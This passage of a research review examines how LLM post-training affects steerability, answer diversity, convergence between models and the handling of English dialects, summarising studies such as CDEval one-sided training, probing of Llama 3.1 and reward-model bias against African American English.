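Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At a beta of 1,000, 93% of default answers took the majority's side after a quarter of the labels were reversed, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. Reversing 45% reduced the share to 70%, still well above the 55% of labels that favoured that side.

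The minority view had largely disappeared before reinforcement learning began. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on at least 83% of questions in every test. Each question had only one label, as most of InstructGPT's comparisons did, and the reward models generalised the more common view across questions, as they would if the reversed labels were mistakes.

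### Lost or hidden?

A model may fail to follow a steering instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or because it identifies that answer but gives the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition prompt to try to distinguish them. Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11% in Llama-3.1. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller group, the model identified the right answer but did not give it, as would be expected of refusal.

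The researchers then trained the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. This recognition tuning included no steering instructions. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90% on test questions, including those about work and family. By the end, the models still chose the originally trained answer on 90% of neutral questions. The average steering score for written answers also recovered, reaching 6.63, slightly above the 6.28 from before any training.

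Recovery was less clean in some runs. One model, trained toward short-term goals, kept its trained default on only 35% of questions. Another, trained toward care over competition, gave usable written replies only 21% of the time after tuning. Recognition tuning is also designed to leave the one-sided default in place. Changing that default requires a different objective, such as the stance-distribution matching that Dierking and colleagues also propose.

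They repeated the SFT and recognition-tuning experiments on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The poles were now the majority opinions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on 719 political questions, and of atheists and Protestants on 97 religious ones. The table compares these results with those for Llama-3.1 on the cultural questions. The religious results come from only 50 test questions.

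| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Trained answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| | Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics | Trained answer by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion | Trained answer by default | 50% | 89% | 89% |
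| | Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |

(The 50% figures are averages over runs toward opposite poles. The model had a strong political leaning before training, and gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time.)

The survey results weaken the case for a link between recognition and steerability. One-sided training made the model less steerable on political questions, while its recognition score more than doubled. Steering also does not seem to require recognition. Before training, the model followed both instructions on 46% of the political questions but recognised both answers on only 13%. On at least 33% of the questions, then, it could adopt each group's view but failed the recognition test. The same is true of at least 12% of the cultural questions.

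The recognition test also can't fully distinguish missing knowledge from habit. A model trained to pick the planning answer whenever it sees two options about travel will fail the test, whatever information it has about flexibility, because passing requires it to pick the other answer once. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the time. Llama-3.1 passed only 11% of the time, which fits a fixed habit better than a simple lack of knowledge. Its written answers also suggest a habit, since it could still argue for positions that it had stopped selecting from a list.

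Recognition tuning is also only partial evidence that the ability had survived. It raised steerability above its original level on all three sets of questions, and to nearly double that level on religion, so it must have taught the model something new as well as restoring what it could do before. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may be transfer between the two tasks. They did not give the same tuning to a model without one-sided training, which would have shown how much of the recovery was relearning. Still, the recovery was fast, which suggests that most of the ability was intact, because a few hundred questions are unlikely to teach a model from scratch what collectivism or restraint means.

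Research on forgetting in neural networks makes it more plausible that a model can lose access to an ability without losing the ability itself. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a fast loss of access, which affects all older facts together, from a slower erosion of individual facts. It also cites earlier work in which language models regained apparently lost abilities after a change of prompt or a few old examples. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, a LessWrong post, describes training a model on data marked as either mode A or mode B. The model's performance got worse only when the prompt specified mode B, so the training can't have caused a general loss of ability.

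### Partisan structure inside Llama 3.1

Dierking and colleagues measured only their models' outputs. If fine-tuning hides views without erasing them, some trace should remain in a model's internal activity. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for such a trace by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct version. Meta trained the Instruct version with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which developers generate several answers and train on the best. It used no reinforcement learning, although people often describe such models as products of RLHF.

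Tam's main tool was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Trained on the Instruct model's processing of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, the probe found a direction in that activity that separates the two parties. Given one tweet from each party, it scores the Republican tweet higher about 94% of the time. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam also asked the Instruct model which party a tweet came from, and it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the probe compared pairs of tweets while the model judged single ones. But the gap is relevant to the recognition test because a model may encode a distinction internally and still do poorly when asked about it.

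Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often completed them as a partisan would, here with "a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the policy neutrally. The base model's scores along the partisan direction spanned about 1.75, and the Instruct model's spanned about 0.40. Tam also broke the activity down into smaller components and identified five that corresponded to recognisable party talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These five were sometimes active in the base model but were all at zero in the Instruct model for every sentence.

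Tam tested whether these components could still affect the text by adding some of them while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden component added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The probe shows directly that the neutral-sounding Instruct model still separates the parties. But the connection between that separation and the model's text can't be completely cut, because a stronger push along the whole partisan direction did change the text in Tam's earlier experiments. Depending on the direction of the push, the sentence about Medicare for All ended with praise for comprehensive coverage or with "a nightmare for taxpayers".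 Tam also points out that adding a component moved the internal partisan score equally in both versions, but this was bound to happen because the same numbers were added to both and measured along the same line. Because the probe was trained on the Instruct model, it is weaker evidence about how the base model represented the parties, so it can't establish that post-training left their representation unchanged.

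Tam studied a different kind of training from that in the CDEval experiments. Meta's post-training produced balance between two parties, whereas Dierking and colleagues rewarded only one side. Tam also did not test whether the Instruct model gives a conservative answer when a user asks for one. Tam does show that a model's default answers can lose nearly all sign of a distinction that remains inside the model. Using a similar probe on the CDEval models before and after one-sided training would test more directly than recognition prompts whether the other view is lost or only hidden.

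### How far this applies to deployed assistants

The models may have lost the ability to express the opposing view because one-sided training damaged their instruction-following in general. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar damage from narrow training on topics unrelated to values. Training one model on nutrition cut the share of non-food questions it acknowledged from 99.6% to 10.7%. The CDEval models still took the trained side when instructed to, but they would have done so without instructions, so this doesn't show whether their general instruction-following survived. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in French, would test this better.

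The source of the damage may not matter much to a user, whose request for another view fails either way, but it matters a great deal for predicting how commercial models will behave, because their developers train them on many varied instructions. Training that often rewards a model for responses it would not give by default creates an incentive to stay steerable that the CDEval models lacked. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training when the experiment began, and like the other two models it started out highly steerable on the cultural questions. Post-training had evidently not removed its ability to express other views, and removing it took hundreds of examples that all favoured the same view.

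The effect also depends on the type of training. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting in models of up to 80 billion parameters, found that instruction fine-tuning changed models' abilities and default behaviour the most. Preference optimization changed them less and could partly restore abilities that had declined. This fits the DPO runs at low beta, which changed the default almost completely but preserved most of the steerability. Released models may still be less steerable than they could be, and *Spectrum Tuning* found reduced steerability across three model families.

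The experiment may understate the problem in ordinary use. Its steering prompts stated a principle outright and told the model that any answer inconsistent with it was wrong. Users rarely express their values so clearly or insist so strongly, and Dierking and colleagues point out that a deployed model usually has to work out which principle applies before it can follow it. A model could pass every steering test and still miss what a user's story about a family disagreement implies about their values. The experiment also used only one training run per setting, so the smaller differences between settings could be due to chance.

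The experiments are most informative about training data that always favours one side of a disagreement and never calls for the other. A developer could create such data unintentionally, for instance by rewarding the same kind of career advice in every conversation about work. Recognition tuning might be a safeguard that needs little data, since a few hundred questions that required the model to identify both sides were enough to make most of the trained models steerable again. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether including such questions from the start would prevent the loss of steerability.

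## Are released chat models less adaptable than their base models?

In some ways they are. In studies that compare chat models with their own base models, the chat models are often worse at working out a person's views from examples and usually give a narrower range of answers, but they are much better at carrying out a plain request. These chat models went through ordinary post-training on varied data, so they are closer to what people use than the copies that Dierking and colleagues trained toward one side of cultural questions. Most of them are small open models, though, because companies often don't let outsiders test the base versions of their commercial models.

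### Predicting a person's next answer

The most direct comparison is in *Spectrum Tuning*, which introduced Spectrum Suite, a test suite of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Most of the tasks have no single output that is right for everybody. Many consist of one person's survey answers, opinions or ratings. Some don't involve people, such as estimating an unknown distribution from a few numbers drawn from it.

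In a typical task, the model reads a short description, then a series of questions with one person's answers, and predicts that person's answer to the next question. For example, it might see what a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international poll, said about religion and family, then predict what they said about work. The researchers tested predictions after one earlier answer, after two, and so on (up to 21 for this survey), and averaged the results.

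They compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They tried three prompt formats with each chat model and reported the best result, so a low score is less likely to be due to an unfamiliar format. The table counts comparisons, each between a base model and its chat version on one task.

| What the researchers measured | Comparisons | Chat version worse | No significant difference | Chat version better |
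|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy on general capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Loss on multiple-choice tasks, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on multiple-choice tasks, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss on free-text tasks, all three | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |

(The published counts for the two accuracy rows add up to one less than their totals.)

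Post-training reduced accuracy on Spectrum Suite five times as often as it improved it. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what preference fine-tuning trains models to do. Some of the drops were small. On the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama.

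### Eliciting a skill and steering to a person

The capability tasks also put worked examples in the prompt, but those examples identify a task the model can already do. For example, three English sentences with their French translations show that the task is translation. The researchers call this capability elicitation. Each question has one right answer, so a model can give that answer nearly all the probability without performing worse.

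Steering requires the model to learn something new from the prompt, such as whether a particular respondent trusts their neighbours, because its training doesn't include that information. The model has to start with a spread of possibilities and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. If somebody's last five dinners contained no meat, a vegetarian dinner on Friday becomes much more likely, but not certain.

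Chat models usually did as well as base models or better when examples were used to elicit a skill, so post-training had not simply stopped them from learning from examples. They had more trouble when the examples had to override what they would otherwise have predicted.

The researchers suggest three explanations, which they did not test. Post-training may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to shift. It may involve too much practice on tasks with one correct answer. Or it may fit models too closely to particular benchmarks.

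The loss figures are consistent with very strong expectations. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Gemma's loss on the World Values Survey rose from 1.50 in the base model to 4.10 in the chat version, so its typical probability for the actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the chat version made only slightly more mistakes than the base model, but it gave its wrong answers much higher probabilities.

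Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On the same survey, Gemma's calibration error rose from 1.5 percentage points in the base model to 22 in the chat version. On the tasks held out for final testing, the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. The chat version of Llama was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks, so post-training does not always cause severe overconfidence.

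Overconfidence about users' preferences matters more as models begin to act on users' behalf. The researchers point out that an agent should go ahead when it has good reason to be sure of a user's preference and ask when it doesn't, but a model that is nearly certain after two survey answers has little reason to ask.

The weakness Spectrum Suite shows in chat models is in picking up evidence that a user never spells out. Its individual tasks mostly make the model infer what a person is like, so they don't show that chat models disobey a user who says "I'm vegan". The CDEval prompts stated the principle to follow, and chat models did well on those before their one-sided training.

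### How many different answers?

The same researchers measured the range of models' answers on 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program can check. They generated 100 answers per task and counted the distinct valid ones. When the prompt only described the task, base models averaged 5.8 and chat models 11.7. When it also included three examples, base models averaged 44.2 and chat models 20.7.

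The base models had the wider usable range, but only when the user supplied examples. Without examples, fewer than a fifth of their answers were valid. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 dissertation from the University of Washington, describes base models as easier to steer and better at matching distributions, but less usable because they follow instructions poorly.

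Chat models were also worse at distributional pluralism, which is the ability to reproduce a target distribution such as the split of opinion in a survey. They were further from the target than their base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.

### Where the range narrows

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines when models lose variety, using the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released copies of the model from each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

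| Training route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning alone) | not used | not used | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while DPO reduced Instruct's diversity far more than Think's. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model, and it raised diversity from 38% to 62%. SFT can evidently increase a model's diversity as well as reduce it.

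Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training examples. Two teacher models wrote the answers in Think's examples, whereas Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The researchers acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model may also have contributed. DPO probably removed little variety from Think's answers because little remained.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but learned less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. They also had no preference fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about RLHF.

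Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while 16 from the trained models were about as varied as 2.6. The judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so the training helps a user who wants one good story but gives less variety to a user who wants several to choose from.

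Varied wording can hide this narrowing. Think's stories scored higher than the base model's for variety of vocabulary (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54). Think also lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. The measure doesn't show whether any perspectives were lost, or which ones.

### Do different models give the same answer?

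Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching models may not help a user much when one model has a narrow range. They had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of answers by comparing embeddings, with a maximum score of 1.

Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

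A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. To account for this, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the apparent agreement between models therefore comes from answering the same question.

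After this correction, the effect is smaller but still present. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. Whether that range is narrow depends on what people would write, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

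*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with about 90 human answers in each of 13 languages. Of the 253 pairs among its 23 models, 245 gave answers more alike than two people's answers. The other eight all involved one of two tiny models whose output broke down in languages other than English. This is better evidence that models converge than a similarity score alone.

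*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were about 41% closer in narrative structure than stories written from similar but distinct prompts. Human writers given the same prompt might also produce similarly structured stories, but Payam had no human stories that could test this.

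### Variety depends on what is counted

Factual claims show a different trend. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They used another model to split the answers into 70 million claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing. They measured diversity by the effective number of claims, which is how many equally common claims would be as diverse as the model's own.

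The number of claims per topic rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621. The top pages from a Google search had 3,110, about 19% more, and the method probably understates the search results' advantage. Models' responses were more diverse when they had search results to draw on. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

All 27 systems were chat models, so their post-training did not prevent diversity from increasing from one generation to the next. But Wright and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't show how much post-training reduced any model's diversity. Their finding is also compatible with a narrow default, because they varied the wording of the question, while Jiang and colleagues repeated the same question. A model may give one person nearly the same answer every time but still give different facts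 to people who ask in different ways. Higher total diversity also doesn't mean that every country's knowledge is better represented. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

A single diversity score can also hide what kind of variety a model has. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Gemini and GPT-5-mini answered 15 survey questions while playing assigned people. Human answers varied along almost ten effective dimensions, meaning roughly independent patterns of response, but each model's varied along only about five. Gemini's answers varied more overall than GPT-5-mini's, but along slightly fewer dimensions. With fewer dimensions, a simulated person's answer to one question makes the others easier to predict, as it would for a stereotype.

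Teaching materials have a similar problem. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that about 96% of the mathematics problems models wrote required students to compute or construct something. Few required them to analyse someone else's reasoning. A teacher could therefore receive hundreds of differently worded problems that all exercise the same skill. Corrections made up 56% of the models' comments on essays, compared with 25% of human teachers' comments.

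### A narrow range and poor steerability are separate findings

A model can give a narrow range of default answers and still be easy to steer. For example, it might suggest chicken every Friday but plan vegan meals well when asked. Successful steering may even reduce variety. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts that leave the cultural setting implicit with prompts that state it. Answers were more alike with the explicit prompts in 21 of 23 combinations of model and language. This could be a sign of stereotyping, but users want some narrowing, because a request for a Turkish dish should rule out most other dishes.

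Instructions can also change a model's narrow defaults. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so the rewording mostly spread answers more evenly over ideas the models already produced.

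Still, the same training could damage both properties. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will repeat itself, and it will change its prediction about a person only when given unusually strong evidence. Both properties declined in the models that *Spectrum Tuning* compares, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### What released models can't show about the cause

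A base model and its chat version differ in example answers, preference data, rewards, amount of training and prompt format. Comparing them also doesn't isolate the effect of having a single norm. The chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama all learned to be general-purpose assistants, and becoming any kind of assistant might have made them less adaptable.

A base model can also look varied or repetitive depending on the prompt, which changes the gap between it and a chat model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time, and it offered varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, 87% of its completions compared time to a river, even though the model had no post-training.

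Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned this base model on about a thousand examples. Including one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river most often. The sandwich metaphor affected its output only when they repeated it five to seven times. A single example of a comparison that the model already tended to make had a much larger effect. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning mostly reveals and amplifies habits from pretraining.

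Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Think and Instruct share a base model but had very different ranges after SFT. Fortier and colleagues also studied only five metaphor topics, and the most common comparison sometimes changed between the base version of Llama and the chat version Meta released.

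## Does fine-tuning widen gaps between speakers of different dialects and languages?

Fine-tuning can widen these gaps. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that post-training made models much better at following conversations in American, Indian and Nigerian English. But it helped most with American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

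A model can serve dialect speakers badly in at least three ways. It may misunderstand them. Even when it understands them, it may reply in a different variety of English, so that someone who writes "colour" gets "color" back. When asked to polish an email, it may change the writing until it no longer sounds like its author. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a model can do one without the others. Misunderstanding is clearly a harm, but it is less clear whether speakers want replies in their own dialect.

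### Understanding different Englishes

Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word, without using certain related words, and another player guesses it. They cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked a model to supply the word. They tested nine models from two families, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, including versions from different stages of training, so they could see at which stage a gap appeared.

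The base models did badly for everybody, with an accuracy of about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. The table shows how many percentage points SFT added to Mistral's accuracy in two separately trained models.

| Model after SFT | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone increased American speakers' lead over Indian speakers by 14 to 16 points. Preference fine-tuning changed much less. It significantly raised one Mistral model's accuracy for American speakers, but its effects on the other Mistral model were too small to distinguish from chance.

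Some of this widening was almost inevitable, because when a model fails 92% of the time, its accuracy can't differ much between groups. But American speakers also gained more in relative terms. If Mistral started near 8% for each group, the first round of SFT multiplied its accuracy by nearly five for Americans and nearly three for Indians. The groups also played separate games, so differences in how people gave hints may account for part of the gap.

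Fine-tuning had mixed effects on performance in other languages. Ryan and colleagues tested nine, including Arabic, Finnish and Swahili. On multiple-choice reading questions, post-training improved performance in most languages and didn't significantly reduce it in any. When models had to extract an answer from a paragraph, the Tülu and Starling models improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% for Starling, 8.2% for Tülu, 9.7% for Zephyr and 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat.

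The SFT data probably explains much of this pattern. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but about 13% of their examples were in other languages. Only 71 of roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English and contained no Bengali. A modest amount of multilingual data may therefore be enough to improve performance in other languages, while performance can decline in a language that is almost absent from the data. Ryan and colleagues studied models that other people had trained, so they couldn't test this by adding Bengali examples.

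Later models still have trouble telling dialects apart. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on matching conversations in nine national varieties of English, generated using rules for vocabulary, spelling and grammar that linguists from those countries had checked. The models had to identify the variety or pick the reply that suited it. The best models were right about 70% of the time. None reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised it 33% of the time and mistook it for American 31% of the time. Models tended to label Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British.

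Oh and colleagues imagine a British user who asks a shopping agent for red pants and means underwear. A model that assumes the user is American will order trousers. But their tests measured only whether models recognised a language variety, not whether they misread requests. A model can usually answer a Canadian's question correctly without recognising that the user is Canadian. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

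Fine-tuning can also reduce this weakness. After Qwen3-8B was trained on the generated conversations, its accuracy on the shortest ones rose from about 30% to about 90%. On real speech and writing from six countries, its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3%.

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) examined which stages of training affect dialect understanding. They gave three small models extra pretraining on English from 18 regions, then supervised fine-tuning, then either direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Scores on dialect tests depended mainly on the extra pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the last stage usually changed them only slightly. Ryan and colleagues had also found that preference fine-tuning had little effect on understanding.

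Exposure to more varieties did not reliably make the models fairer. Painter and colleagues compared models' scores on a set of standard language tests with their scores on a version rewritten in African American English. Qwen3-8B initially scored 12 points lower on the rewritten version, but the gap disappeared after SFT. The gap also narrowed for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but mostly because their scores on the standard version fell. Dialect speakers don't benefit from a gap that narrows only because the model serves other people worse.

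### How reward models score African American English

If a reward model misjudges answers to dialect speakers, preference fine-tuning may teach the chat model to serve them badly. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this for African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. (They use the newer name African American Language.)

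Mire and colleagues started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher. They then translated the prompts and answers into African American English using rules for grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

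All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. For the question about the PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN when the text was in Standard English, but scored the answer above the refusal when the text was in African American English.

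This loss of accuracy could contribute to dialect speakers being misunderstood. Mire and colleagues also found that when a prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored Standard English replies higher than the same replies in African American English. Training on such scores would discourage a chat model from matching the user's dialect.

The evidence about replies is consistent, but it is weaker than it looks because translation tools produced the dialect texts. Speakers had rated the naturalness of texts from one of these tools at only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have given lower scores for awkward writing as well as for dialect. On 2,365 pairs that included real tweets and speech, nine reward models scored the African American English version higher, six scored it lower and two showed no clear preference. But those texts were not replies, so these results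 don't show how reward models score replies in dialect.

It is also unclear how much of a reward model's bias reaches the chat model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues found that the Starling reward model's strong preferences among countries hardly appeared in the resulting chat model. Researchers therefore need to test chat models directly to find out how preference fine-tuning affects the way they handle dialects.

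### Standard replies for nearly everyone

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 10 open model lineages through post-training. A lineage is a series of published versions of one model, saved after successive stages.

The researchers wrote 287 everyday requests, each in several versions with the same content. In one, a user asks for tips on buying theatre tickets for "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", while the Standard English version has "keeps". Other versions use British or Australian spelling, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), Nigerian Pidgin, Appalachian English, or a more formal or informal style. If a model answers two versions differently, the cause must be how the request was written.

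Convergence is a reply's shift toward the user's own way of speaking. To measure it, Kou and colleagues first calculate how much dialect a text contains:

$$D = \frac{\text{dialect forms}}{\text{dialect forms} + \text{standard forms where a dialect form was possible}}$$

They ignore anything the reply copies from the request, so repeating "keep dragging" earns no credit. The convergence ratio then compares the difference between replies with the difference between requests:

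$$CR = \frac{D(\text{replies to dialect requests}) - D(\text{replies to standard twins})}{D(\text{dialect requests}) - D(\text{standard twins})}$$

Suppose the dialect requests use dialect forms in 40% of possible places and their twins use none. If the replies use them in 2% and 0% of places respectively, the ratio is 0.05. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the user's dialect makes no difference. (For spelling, Singlish and Pidgin, the researchers counted features per 100 words instead, because replies contain few places where a dialect form could appear.)

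The table shows the ratios for one model, OLMo-2-7B.

| User's variety | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Informal Standard English | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| African American English | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

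DPO made models match informal language less in all 10 lineages and British spelling less in nine. Formal language was an exception, and OLMo-2-7B still partly matched it after DPO, with a ratio of 0.141.

Post-training removed what little matching of African American English there was. Even when the base model continued the user's text, the setting most likely to produce imitation, its matching ratio was only 0.022. Matching of British spelling fell far more, but it was also much higher before post-training. Fine-tuning is therefore not the main reason speakers of African American English get replies in Standard English.

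The models could still write in African American English when told that the user wrote in it and that they should reply in the same variety. With these instructions, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used the dialect's features at 0.567 of the rate found in authentic text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 0.588 and OLMo-3-7B reached 0.411. Like the CDEval models that Dierking and colleagues trained with gentle DPO, these models had a narrow default but kept much of their in-context steerability. However, the figures measure only how often features appear, and a reply that uses many of them can still caricature the dialect.

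Commercial chatbots are less uniform than the open models. Kou and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The chatbots' ratios were at most 0.009 for African American English and between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling. For Nigerian Pidgin they ranged from 0.116 to 0.502, whereas no post-trained open model exceeded 0.046. Post-training therefore doesn't inevitably make a model reply to every dialect in standard English, although the companies don't publish enough to show what made the difference.

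### What a training step favours

Training can affect two users differently even when both get replies in Standard English. To detect such differences, Kou and colleagues looked at how each stage of training changed the probabilities of replies that the model might never give.

For each request they prepared two replies with the same content, one in Standard English and one in the user's variety. They then calculated the matching bonus:

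$$MB = \big[\hat r(x_v, y_v) - \hat r(x_v, y_{std})\big] - \big[\hat r(x_{std}, y_v) - \hat r(x_{std}, y_{std})\big]$$

Here $x_v$ is the request in variety $v$ and $x_{std}$ is the same request in Standard English, while $y_v$ and $y_{std}$ are the replies in each. The term $\hat r(x,y)$ is the change in the log-probability of reply $y$ to request $x$ during a training stage, divided by the length of the reply. The first bracket shows how far training favoured the dialect reply when the user wrote in dialect. The second shows the same for a user who wrote in Standard English, and subtracting it removes any general shift towards or away from the dialect. A positive bonus means that training favoured matching this kind of user.

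For African American English, the DPO bonus was negative in nine of the 10 lineages. For British and Australian spelling, it was mostly close to zero. After the researchers adjusted for reply length and how probable each reply already was, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all 10 lineages. The average difference was 0.020 in log-probability per token, or about 2% in each token's probability, which is small for one token but adds up over a long reply. SFT showed the same contrast in the lineages where the researchers could measure it.

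The result depends partly on the adjustment, since the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite pattern without it. Kou and colleagues also chose this test after registering their plans. In the analysis they had planned, the effect was positive in nine lineages but clearly positive in only two.

The contrast also does not prove that models learn social prestige, because spelling may be easier for models to match than grammar. British and Australian English differed from the standard in spelling, whereas African American English differed mostly in grammar. Singlish particles such as "lah" provide a partial check because they, too, are small changes to individual words. In seven lineages, their bonus had the opposite sign to that of British spelling, so the kind of feature may not fully explain the contrast.

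The training data also contained almost no prompts from dialect users. Kou and colleagues' detectors flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data and 0.64% in Tülu-3's, and many such flags are false alarms. So developers probably didn't teach this preference deliberately. It may have come from habits the model already had, or from preferences about other kinds of writing.

### American English in the training data

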